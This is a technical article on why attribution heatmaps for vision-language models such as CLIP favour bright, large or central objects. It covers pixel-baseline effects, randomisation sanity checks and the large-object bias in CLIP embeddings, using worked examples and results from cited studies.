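# Visual salience bias in explanations of vision-language models

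## How heatmaps for image-text models are made and what they claim

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes both images and text as input. Some VLMs score how well a caption fits a picture, and others answer questions about the picture in words. To show which part of the picture led to a score or an answer, developers overlay a heatmap, usually red where the evidence supposedly was and blue where there was little. The technical term for this is an attribution map, a grid that gives each pixel, or each small square of the image, a score for its part in the model's output.

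Such maps already come with commercial-grade systems. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a radiology model that drafts reports from scans and offers heatmaps to answer the question "where in the image did this answer come from?" A user can also request a map for a single word, such as "effusion" or "left".

Anyone who looks at enough of these maps runs into the same disappointment. The question names something small or abstract, and the heat sits on something bright, colourful, large or central. Those properties make up visual salience, which is how much a region stands out whatever anyone asks about it. Salience bias is the tendency of an attribution map to favour salient regions over the referent, the thing in the image that a word or question names. (Much of the literature calls every attribution map a "saliency map", which is unfortunate, since a map under that name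 need not follow visual salience at all.)

### From pixels to patches

Most VLMs take in images through some version of the Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The transformer cuts an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels. A 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned matrix turns into one vector, the patch's token. The network adds a vector encoding the patch's position to each token, then sends all the tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, the tokens exchange information by attention. Every token computes weights over all the tokens, which add up to 1, and takes in a weighted average of their contents.

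Because tokens exchange information, any heatmap is harder to interpret. After a few layers, the token that began as the top-left patch may carry information about the bottom right, but a map made from late layers will still place that token's score over the top-left pixels.

The Vision Transformer has one extra token, the class token (CLS), which starts with no image content. It collects content from the patches layer by layer, and its final state represents the whole image.

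A CLIP-type model has separate encoders for images and text. Each reduces its input to a single vector, $F_I$ for the image and $F_T$ for the text, and the match score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$S = \frac{F_I \cdot F_T}{\|F_I\|\,\|F_T\|}$$

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. A batch of $N$ pairs has $N^2$ possible image-text pairings. Training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the other $N^2 - N$. This objective rewards the model for matching images with their captions, but not for locating what a word refers to in the image.

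Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grad-ECLIP* that CLIP computes the score from the class token alone and does not use the patch tokens of the final layer. Making a heatmap over patches therefore requires an assumption to reconstruct what each patch passed to the class token earlier.

A generative VLM is a language model that receives image tokens beside the text and writes an answer. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, describe the usual chain: an image encoder, then an adapter (a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into the kind the language model works with), then the language model. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, writes the result as one long sequence, with $K$ image tokens first, then the prompt, then the answer:

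$$x = [\,v_1,\dots,v_K,\; p_1,\dots,p_M,\; y_1,\dots,y_T\,]$$

The model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token can draw on everything before it, including the image and the prompt. Each token therefore needs its own heatmap, and a heatmap for the whole answer has to combine these in some way.

Models currently differ in how they process an image before it reaches the language model. According to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), most still use an encoder trained beforehand for another purpose, such as matching images with captions. Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch together with the language model, and a few recent models drop the encoder and feed patches almost directly into the language model. Many models also merge neighbouring tokens to save computation. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an adapter that compresses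 each 2 by 2 block into one token. In Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), an image of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 1,024 patches and then 256 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. A heatmap made from the language model's tokens has no finer resolution than that, even if it looks smooth after software blurs it over the photograph.

### Four families of map

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) sorts 13 attribution methods for image classifiers into four families, and *DEX-AR* (2026) sorts methods for generative VLMs into three. Neither has a family for maps that compare image patches with words, which matter a lot for CLIP-type models, so this section groups the methods slightly differently.

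Gradient-based maps estimate how much a model's output would change if a pixel changed slightly. For an output score $F_c$ and an image $x$, the simplest version is the absolute value of the derivative, $M = |\partial F_c/\partial x|$. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, adds up derivatives along a path from a baseline image (often plain black) to the real one. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a chosen layer inside the network, weights each by its average gradient, sums them and keeps the positive part. All of these methods need access to the model's internals, and choosing a layer for Grad-CAM can be tricky. In CLIP, the final patch tokens have no gradient because the score doesn't depend on them, so Zhao and colleagues had to run Grad-CAM one layer earlier.

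Attention-based maps display the attention weights themselves, without computing gradients. The weights show how much the class token or an answer token took from each patch. Attention rollout chains the weights of successive layers together. In a CLIP-type model the image encoder never receives the text, so raw attention gives the same map for "key" as for "mug". In a generative VLM the weights can change with the question. In both cases they measure what *AnswerMap* (2026) calls routing, which is how much the model read from a place, not what difference the reading made. Some methods try to fix this by multiplying each attention weight $A$ by its gradient $g$ and keeping the positive products, $G = \mathrm{ReLU}(g \odot A)$. Shen builds on this hybrid, which could be classed as either gradient-based or attention-based.

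Patch-text similarity maps compare each image patch directly with the text. Methods such as MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery project a patch's late-layer vector into the space shared by image and text vectors, then score the patch by its cosine similarity to the text vector. The resulting maps respond to the text and can locate objects fairly well. Zhao and colleagues object that these patch features are "not necessarily used in the final prediction". A patch's vector can be similar to the vector for "key" even if the patch contributed nothing to the match score.

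To make a removal-based map, one hides part of the image, runs the model again and records how far the output falls. Occlusion hides one cell at a time, while RISE hides thousands of random combinations. The scores measure changes in the output itself, and the method requires no access to the model's internals, so it also works on closed models that report answer probabilities. Removal is slow because each map takes many runs of the model. *AnswerMap* counts 65 runs for an 8 by 8 occlusion map and 4,000 to 8,000 for a RISE map. On a single graphics card, Zhao and colleagues measured 6.2 seconds per image for RISE and about 0.01 seconds for Grad-CAM or raw attention. *AnswerMap* builds its own maps by the reverse procedure, showing the model one strip of the image at a time. The score then measures whether a part is sufficient, whereas occlusion measures whether it is necessary.

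Four heatmaps of one image can differ even when each is computed correctly, because sensitivity, routing, resemblance and the effect of removal are different quantities. Their shared red-to-blue colour scale makes them look like four estimates of the same quantity.

### Two readings of a map on the wrong object

A hypothetical photograph of a desk is divided into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. A red mug covers 49 of the 196 patches, and a small grey key covers 4. Someone asks a VLM "What colour is the key?" and the heatmap highlights the mug.

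Either the model used the mug, or it used the key and the heatmap is wrong. The answer "grey" doesn't show which, because keys are usually grey and the model could have given that answer without using the key's pixels. If the model used the mug, the fault is in the model, and a better heatmap would only show the fault more clearly. If the heatmap is wrong, retraining the model is wasted effort.

Localisation is how well a map's high scores coincide with the referent, the object the text refers to. Faithfulness is how well the map shows what the model used, whether or not that is the referent. If the text refers to some other object, a map that highlights a mug localises badly, but it is faithful if the model used the mug.

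Measuring localisation requires only an outline around the key, but measuring faithfulness requires an experiment. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov et al., 2026) treats a map as "a claim about causes" that must hold up under intervention, which seems right. The usual intervention is a deletion test, which hides the region the map marks and checks whether the answer changes more often than when a control region of equal size is hidden.

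*AnswerMap* reports such a test on Qwen3-VL-4B, a small generative VLM, using questions about text in photographs that the model had answered correctly. Greying out the eighth of the image ranked highest by attention changed 19% of the answers. The figure was 37% for a map that combines attention with gradients, 49% for occlusion and 53% for AnswerMap's own maps, compared with 8% for a random region. The test favours occlusion, which is itself nearly a deletion test. The gap between 19% and 53% is still too large for all these maps to show equally well what the model used.

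Schaumlöffel and colleagues provide more direct evidence that heatmaps misidentify what a model relies on. They asked LLaVA-1.5, a simple generative VLM, to list the objects in photographs, then overwrote chosen image tokens with an average token that carries no particular content. With all tokens intact, the smaller version of the model named the target object 58% of the time. Overwriting the object's own tokens, about 8% of the image, reduced this to 19%. Overwriting the same number of tokens ranked highest by integrated gradients reduced it only to 44%, and overwriting random tokens reduced it to 57%. The gradient ranking was better than chance but missed much of what the model depended on. The gap was wider for InternVL-3.5, a newer model. Overwriting the object's tokens reduced naming from 83% to 33%, while overwriting the top 16% by integrated gradients reduced it only to 71%. The experimenters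 kept only photographs in which painting out the object made the models stop reporting it, so they knew beforehand that the object mattered. The same ranking might do better on pictures where the surroundings make the object easy to guess.

A faithful map can also highlight areas outside the expected region. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that sorts brain scans by tumour type. Earlier work had found that a model can predict the type in their data set from information outside the tumour. A faithful map of a model that did so would highlight areas outside the tumour and score lower on localization as a result.

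In that paper's main experiment, Akter and colleagues trained a second classifier with an added objective that keeps its Grad-CAM maps consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The share of the map inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%, but the tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. An insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, a deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and a third score stayed at 0.57. The maps looked more medical, with no consistent evidence that they were more faithful. The experiment used one data set, one random seed and one network, which was not a VLM, so it shows only that this gap can occur.

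A heatmap that highlights the right region does not guarantee a correct answer either. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases in which a VLM's attention falls on the right region but its text gives that region the wrong attribute. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested the common intuition that a concentrated attention map goes with a reliable answer. Over 3,090 examples from three model families, the correlation between concentration and correctness was 0.001. Hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention did lower accuracy by 8 to 11 points, so attention has some bearing on the answer, though hiding any 30% of the patches would probably lower accuracy somewhat.

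Heatmaps can still help people predict a model's behavior. Zhao and colleagues asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher for a given image. Participants guessed right 68% of the time without heatmaps and 80% with them. The study used only ten images, and it provides little evidence about any single map.

### How much of the map a small object can hold

Now suppose the map of the desk is a good one. It gives each key patch a score of 6, each mug patch 2 and each background patch 0.5, so the peak is correctly on the key.

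Attribution mass is the sum of the scores inside a region, usually given as a share of the whole map. (Akter and colleagues call this share relevance mass accuracy, and *READ* (2026), which deals with video models, calls it energy.) For a region $R$ with $n_R$ patches and an average score of $\bar{s}_R$,

$$\text{share}(R) = \frac{n_R\,\bar{s}_R}{\sum_j n_j\,\bar{s}_j}$$

where the sum runs over all the regions of the image.

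| Region | Patches | Score per patch | Mass | Share of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 4 | 6 | 24 | 12.4% |
| Mug | 49 | 2 | 98 | 50.6% |
| Background | 143 | 0.5 | 71.5 | 37.0% |
| Whole image | 196 | | 193.5 | 100% |

The key scores three times as high as the mug per patch but has only a quarter of the mug's total mass. A viewer can correctly read the map as highlighting the key, based on the hottest spot, or the mug, based on the total heat.

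An object's mass is its average score times its area, so size affects mass even when the model and the method work correctly. For the key to match the mug's mass, each key patch would need a score of 24.5, more than twelve times that of a mug patch. A flat map, which contains no information, would still put 25% of its mass on the mug and 2% on the key. Compared with a flat map, the key in the example has about six times as much mass and the mug about twice as much.

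The faint background, at 0.5 per patch, is barely visible, but its total mass is three times the key's. Software might subtract 0.5 from every score to clean up the picture, which would raise the key's share to 23% and the mug's to 77% without any change in what the model did. A share of mass therefore means little unless the reader knows which score the map treats as zero.

None of this makes the mug's score of 2 a mistake. The model may have used the mug a little, for instance to rule it out as the thing in question. Bias begins where the mug gets more than its part in the answer warrants, and salience can bring that about at several points:

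1. Pixel arithmetic. Some gradient formulas multiply by a pixel's difference from the baseline image, so brightness and colour go straight into the score.
2. The image encoder. The one vector that stands for the whole image may hold mostly the large object in the middle.
3. The patch grid. A small object may share its few tokens with its surroundings. *PCLM* (2026), a method for finding small targets with CLIP, examines magnified windows of the image.
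4. Attention sinks, which are image tokens that draw high attention whatever the text says.
5. The question. Words for relations, abstractions or absent things may have no region to point to.
6. The way parts are hidden. Covering a mug disturbs far more of the image than covering a key.
7. The model itself, which may really rely on conspicuous objects. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) measures an object's importance by removing it from the picture and comparing the model's descriptions before and after.
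8. The yardstick, if whoever scores the finished map makes no allowance for the size of the object.

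## Pixel brightness, colour and edges in gradient-based maps

When a gradient-based method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, a bright pixel gets a higher score than a dark one even if the model is equally sensitive to both. This is the simplest cause of salience bias, and it is visible in the formula.

### Where the pixel value enters

Let $S(x)$ be the score that the map should explain, such as CLIP's match score for a caption or a language model's score for the answer "grey". The plain gradient gives pixel $i$ the value

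$$E^{\text{grad}}_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

The pixel's own value is not a factor here, though it can still affect this slope indirectly.

A known weakness of plain gradients is saturation. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues (2020) faded photographs in from black and recorded a classifier's score for the correct class. The score rose early and then flattened, so the gradient at the full photograph can be small even for pixels that the network depends on heavily.

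Two popular remedies bring in the pixel value. Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the pixel:

$$E^{\text{g×i}}_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope along its path by the pixel's distance from the baseline image $\bar{x}$:

$$E^{\text{IG}}_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

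The multiplication is useful because it makes the scores of all the pixels add up to $S(x) - S(\bar{x})$, the total change in output. This property, called completeness, does not hold without the multiplication.

In a linear version of the desk example, the model gives a weight of 1 to each of two pixels, a bright one from the mug (0.9 on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1) and a dark one from the key (0.2). The score is $S = x_{\text{mug}} + x_{\text{key}}$. The slope is constant, so the integral for each pixel equals its weight.

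| Map | Mug pixel (0.9) | Key pixel (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | −0.1 | −0.8 |

The model is the same in every row. Against black, the mug pixel scores four and a half times as high as the key pixel. Against white, the key pixel has the larger score by size, eight times the mug's. Heatmaps often show absolute values, so a viewer would see the heat jump from the mug to the key. (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, work through the linear case too, with a stray factor of one half.)

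When attribution is summed over whole objects, this effect multiplies with the effect of size. Suppose every pixel of the mug's 49 patches has the value 0.9 and every pixel of the key's 4 patches has the value 0.2. With a black baseline, the mug gets 55 times the key's attribution mass, although it is 12 times as large. With a white baseline, the ratio falls to about 1.5.

These numbers are correct. With a black baseline, the method measures how much a pixel adds compared with a black pixel in the same place, and the mug pixel does add more. The mistake is to forget the baseline and read the map as a record of what the model relied on.

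### The colour that counts as zero

CLIP-type models complicate this, because they don't receive raw pixel values. Their preprocessing subtracts a mean $\mu$ from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, so the network's input is $z = (x-\mu)/\sigma$. Zero then stands for the mean colour, a middling grey, instead of black. The slope with respect to $z$ is $\sigma$ times the slope with respect to $x$, so the $\sigma$ cancels:

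$$z_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_i} = (x_i-\mu)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

With $\mu = 0.45$, a round figure close to the values in CLIP's released code, the mug pixel scores 0.45 and the key pixel −0.25, so the mug's score is still larger in magnitude. But a black object would now score −0.45, the same magnitude as the bright mug, and a mean-grey key would score zero however much the model relied on it. Gradient times input on CLIP thus gives larger magnitudes to colours far from the mean, whether they are lighter, darker or more vivid. A saturated red, for example, is far above the mean in the red channel and far below it in green and blue.

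*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) summarises a more general form of this problem, which Kindermans and colleagues had found earlier. Adding a constant to the input can change some maps even when the network's output stays the same. Standardisation includes this kind of shift. If a developer built one copy of CLIP that standardises raw pixels internally and another that expects standardised pixels, the two would return identical match scores but different gradient-times-input maps.

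A "baseline of zeros" is ambiguous when images are standardised, because zeros inserted before standardisation mean black and zeros inserted afterwards mean grey. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tunes the baseline, using either a zero image or the mean pixel value, whichever scored better on training data. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but the resulting map partly reflects the benchmark's scoring method.

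Some uses of integrated gradients on a VLM multiply by something other than pixel values. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) uses a black-image baseline but applies the method at the first block of the language model, so it multiplies by the difference between a token's vector and the vector that the baseline input produces. Brightness can affect such a map only if the image encoder represents it in the token's vector.

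### Is there a neutral baseline?

Sturmfels and colleagues examined the choice of baseline for integrated gradients, using the image classifier Inception V4. The formula gives a score of zero to any pixel that has the same colour as the baseline. With a black baseline, the map for "killer whale" therefore left out the black parts of the whale. They compare this to a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A blood sugar reading of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of zero it would get no importance.

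The alternative baselines also have drawbacks. An image that gives each pixel the most distant value in the permitted range still contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it poorly represents the absence of that information. A blurred copy gives low scores to pixels that resemble their neighbours, so it favours fine detail and edges. Random noise matches some pixels by chance, so the scores need to be averaged over many random baselines. Expected gradients draws its baselines from the training images and averages the results.

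Averaging over many baselines removes only some of the bias. In the linear example, the average score is the weight times the difference between the pixel value and the average baseline value. Uniform noise averages 0.5, so the mug pixel scores 0.4, the key pixel scores −0.3, and a pixel at 0.5 scores zero. In a real network, the slope varies from path to path, so the contributions may not cancel exactly, but they still could.

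To compare baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues erased the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measured how far the classifier's output fell. Training-image and uniform-noise baselines beat most of the others. The blurred baseline also did well when the test erased pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline benefits when the test represents missing pixels the same way. When they instead erased a box around each map's centre of mass, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random noise, possibly because the objects were usually in the middle of the picture. They did not name a best baseline, so a map that changes completely when the baseline changes deserves little trust, and a single map with an unstated baseline is hard to interpret.

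### Maps from networks with random weights

If a map mostly reproduces the picture's own light and dark, it should look much the same whichever network it comes from. Adebayo and colleagues used this idea to test maps from a trained Inception v3 classifier. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers in stages, from the output to the input, and made a new map at each stage. By the end, nothing the network had learned remained, so a map that depends on learning should have changed a great deal.

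In their second test, they trained small networks on pictures of digits and clothing with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set. They then compared the maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps did not change however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM failed too, since it multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

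The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. If it did, the rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Much of the similarity survived when the comparison used absolute values, and an observer could still make out the bird in the example photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Both results follow from the formula, because random weights scramble the gradients and their signs, but the factor $(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$ still contains the picture. The effect was especially strong for digits on a black background, where every background pixel scores zero under any weights.

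This is a problem because people often look at the absolute-value version. An analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation.

### Edges without multiplication

Plain gradients can also pick out visual structure, but for a different reason. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a greyscale image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby filter results are positive. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the gradient does too.

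A one-dimensional version makes this concrete. Take a row of pixels with four at 0.9 followed by four at 0.2, and a filter that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour. In the flat stretches the result is 0. At the two positions beside the boundary it is −0.7, which the network sets to zero. If we count a result of exactly 0 as switched on and ignore the ends of the row, the slopes for the eight pixels are

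$$0,\;0,\;1,\;1,\;-1,\;-1,\;0,\;0$$

The gradient map shows the boundary even though the filter is untrained. A step from 0.9 to 0.8 would produce the same slopes, so contrast matters little here. In real networks, strong edges probably do have an advantage, because a faint edge may not cross the network's thresholds.

When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a photograph by the output of an edge detector, the result closely resembled several types of attribution map. An edge detector involves no model, but people still find its output convincing because they expect an explanation to highlight an object's outline. Sturmfels and colleagues altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit, then trained a network that relied heavily on that corner and got more than 99% right. A smoothed edge map looked sensible because it highlighted the digit,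 while expected gradients correctly highlighted the corner, even though that looked wrong.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) compared edge detectors with attribution methods in *XAI-TRIS*. They generated small grey images containing T-shaped and L-shaped blocks, so they knew which pixels carried the class information. The background was random noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. They trained three types of network and, using only images that the networks classified correctly, scored sixteen attribution methods and four maps that do not depend on the model: two edge filters, random numbers and the image itself. One of their measures, also used in the CLEVR-XAI benchmark, was the share of attribution mass on the blocks.

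On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter, a simple edge filter, beat nearly all the attribution methods in two of the four tasks. In one of those tasks, the block could appear anywhere and in any rotation. In the other, both blocks appeared in every image, and the class depended on whether they were both lighter or both darker than the background, or one was lighter and the other darker.

This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the images suited the edge filter. A block on a smooth background has almost the only sharp edges in the picture, so an edge filter will find it. In a picture of a cluttered desk, the same filter would mark the mug, the key and every sheet of paper. Clark and colleagues themselves advise caution about the task with moving blocks, because they had to make the blocks very conspicuous before the networks could learn it.

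Their scoring also counts as false some attributions that may be faithful. Smoothing makes neighbouring background pixels resemble the noise over the block, and a network can use these pixels to estimate that noise and subtract it. Clark and colleagues call them suppressors and argue that a map should not mark them, because on their own they carry no information about the class. But the network does use them. The low scores therefore show poor localisation, not all of which is necessarily poor faithfulness. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same images to test a way of keeping suppressors out of the map.

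### Newer tests, mostly on classifiers

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeats the weight-randomisation test with 565 photographs on three image classifiers, including the Vision Transformer ViT-B/16. The experimenters randomised all the convolutional and linear layers and measured the correlation between the edge structure of the maps before and after. A correlation near 0 means the structure changed completely, and 1 means it stayed the same.

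| Map | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.07 | 0.07 | – |
| Attention rollout | – | – | 0.15 |

Integrated gradients keeps far more of the image's structure than plain gradients in all three networks, as expected from its formula. The randomisation of ViT-B/16 was incomplete, because the normalisation layers and some attention weights kept their trained values. This probably explains little of the gap, since the plain gradient fell to 0.04 under the same incomplete randomisation. Removal-based methods can also reproduce the image's edges. LIME and KernelSHAP, which hide segments that an algorithm cuts along the image's contours, stayed at about 0.86 on VGG-16 and ViT-B/16.

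SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, looks less safe in *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease detection, than it does in the table. On 40 leaf images, SmoothGrad maps still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the originals after the classifier and the last feature block were randomised, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. The SmoothGrad correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier layers were randomised as well. SmoothGrad had also hit the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM, even though its maps depended less on what the classifier had learned.

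The choice of similarity measure can reverse a ranking of explanation methods. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a medical image classifier, integrated gradients changed most after full randomisation, with a cosine similarity of 0.63 between old and new maps. The top tenth of patches in the model's built-in map overlapped with the original top tenth by only 11%, about what chance would give, although the map's cosine of 0.96 suggested a clear failure to respond to randomisation. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative values.

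The network also matters. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four gradient methods on three object detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* and concluded that the outcome depended more on the detector than on the method. Even guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0, which lacks the type of unit whose negative gradients the method discards, so the method reduces to the plain gradient. They judged the maps partly by eye, on 15 images, so the exact ranking of the detectors means little, but the results still seem a good reason to test each pairing of method and model.

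Researchers also disagree about what failing a randomisation test proves. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting such maps, calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, though a sound method may still fail them. Sturmfels and colleagues added noise to digit images and made its brightness encode the digit. Expected-gradients maps from a network with more than 99% accuracy then looked like those from an untrained network, although the method was not at fault. Yona and colleagues, as described by Padmanabhan and colleagues, argued that the tests depend on how the relevant features are distributed in the images. Guided backpropagation passes their reworked version, which combines several objects or parts of objects in a picture. A failed test on ordinary photographs is still a strong warning, especially where the formula predicts the failure.

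Published tests of this kind on VLMs are scarce, even from 2025 and 2026. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that its attention-based maps break down under random weights, but the model is a classifier and the maps were checked only by eye. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared eleven classifiers and found that pretraining made maps depend more on the learned weights without consistently improving localisation. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) is more relevant to CLIP because it explains distances between embeddings, the vectors a network produces from its inputs. Its maps lost their structure as soon as one layer was randomised, but the method works by masking parts of the input, so it has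 no pixel factor.

The formula contains the factor $(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$ whichever network the gradients come from, so there is no reason to expect VLMs to be an exception. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a typical VLM map this factor accounts for.

### Maps that do not multiply by pixels

Grad-CAM computes a weighted sum of feature maps, which record the strength of learned features at each place, and does not multiply by pixel values. Neither does Grad-ECLIP, which Zhao and colleagues designed for CLIP. It scores patch $i$ by $\lambda_i \sum_c w_c v_{i,c}$, where $v_{i,c}$ is channel $c$ of the patch's value vector in the attention layer, $w_c$ is a gradient-based weight for that channel, and $\lambda_i$ is a softened attention weight for the patch. Raw attention maps and attention rollout use no pixel values either.

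Brightness and colour can still affect all of these maps, but only through the model's features. If a feature responds strongly to vivid red, a patch of the mug will have a large activation. Finding out whether the model's answers respond to colour in the same way requires separate experiments.

Maps with the same method name may come from different formulas. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published variants, finds that some VLM work described as Grad-CAM multiplies gradients directly into attention maps, without the averaging step that defines the original, while other work uses token activations. Neither version includes pixel values. Guided Grad-CAM does reintroduce the image's edges, through guided backpropagation. If an ordinary Grad-CAM map of the desk highlights the red mug, the cause must be the features or how the method weights them. Changing the baseline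 won't help, because the formula doesn't have one.

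## Why large and central objects dominate CLIP's image embedding

A large object covers more of the patches that CLIP combines into a single image vector, or embedding. Experiments confirm that large objects tend to dominate the embedding, and that central ones do too. It is less clear how much this explains heatmaps that highlight the wrong object, because an embedding that mostly represents a mug can still match the word "key" through the patches that show the key.

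### How patches add up in the class token

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) writes what the class token receives in one layer as a sum over tokens $i$ and attention heads $h$, which are parallel copies of the attention step with their own weights:

$$u=\sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\alpha_i^{h}\,W^{h}x_i,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{N}\alpha_i^{h}=1$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$, $\alpha_i^h$ is the class token's attention to it, and $W^h$ is a learned matrix. Token 0 is the class token. Since $u$ is a sum, we can group its terms by object, and an object's total is its average term times its number of patches.

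An object that covers more patches can get more total weight inside the model, just as it can collect more attribution mass on a map. If the class token spread its attention evenly over the desk photograph, the mug's 49 patches would together receive about twelve times as much attention as the key's 4.

Cosine similarity then makes each object's score depend on how much the other objects contribute. Suppose each mug patch adds one unit in the direction of the text "mug", each key patch adds one unit in the direction of "key", the two directions are at right angles, and the background adds nothing. The image vector is then (49, 4), with a length of 49.2. Its cosine is 0.997 with "mug" and 0.08 with "key". If the mug covered twice as many patches, the score for "key" would fall to 0.04, although the key had not changed. Real embeddings are much messier, and attention is never even, so experiments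 are needed to determine whether larger objects dominate in practice.

### The ComCO experiments

In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) built ComCO, a data set of about 190,000 computer-rendered images. Each image shows two to five objects from a list of 72, such as a bus, a banana or a toothbrush. One object is larger than the others, and its position varies so that the effect of size can be separated from the effect of position.

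The retrieval task uses no text. The image encoder produces a vector for each picture, including one picture with several objects and many pictures of single objects. The task retrieves the single-object picture whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the vector of the multi-object picture. If all four objects in a picture had equal weight in its embedding, each would be retrieved about 25% of the time.

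The experimenters repeated the task on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. COCO has no matching single-object pictures, so they took these from another data set. In a second version, they used the objects' names as text instead of pictures. The table gives the large object's share of retrievals in images with four objects.

| Model | ComCO | COCO, matched to pictures | COCO, matched to names |
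|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 65.2% | 43.0% | 51.5% |
| CLIP trained on LAION | 85.5% | 39.4% | 45.5% |
| SigLIP | 77.7% | 36.6% | 47.1% |

LAION is a public collection of more than two billion image-text pairs, and SigLIP is a CLIP-type model with a different training objective. The large object accounted for far more than its one-quarter share in every case. The effect was weaker in real photographs, where the largest object is less cleanly separated from its surroundings. The LAION model was more biased than OpenAI's on ComCO but less so on COCO.

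The ComCO percentages are less precise than they look, and the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Each row of the original table adds up to 100%, so the table seems to leave out every case in which the nearest picture showed something that wasn't in the image. The row for OpenAI's model (65.22, 17.39, 8.70 and 8.70) exactly matches counts of 15, 4, 2 and 2 out of 23, and the LAION row fits counts out of 110. The true counts could be multiples of these, but they may be small. The supplement to *CLIP Under the Microscope* gives 68% for one size of OpenAI's model and 85% for another.

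A second experiment in the supplement shows that the embedding still contains information about the small object. Abbasi and colleagues trained one-layer classifiers to name each object from the image vector alone. In ComCO images with two objects, the classifiers named the large one at least 99.6% of the time and the small one between 26% and 42% of the time, depending on the model. Even 26% is well above the roughly 1.4% expected from random guessing among 72 objects.

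To explain the bias, Abbasi and colleagues measured the class token's attention in 8,000 images with one large and two small objects. The large object received more total attention, which fits their hypothesis that it dominates the embedding because it covers more patches. However, it would also receive more if attention were spread evenly across the image. Showing that the class token attends to large objects more than their area explains would require comparing attention per patch.

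### Captions that name the largest object first

The training data may contribute too. Abbasi and colleagues sampled 200,000 image-caption pairs from LAION, had a language model list the objects in each caption, and measured each object's area in the image with a segmentation tool. In most cases the largest object came early in the caption. COCO captions had the same pattern.

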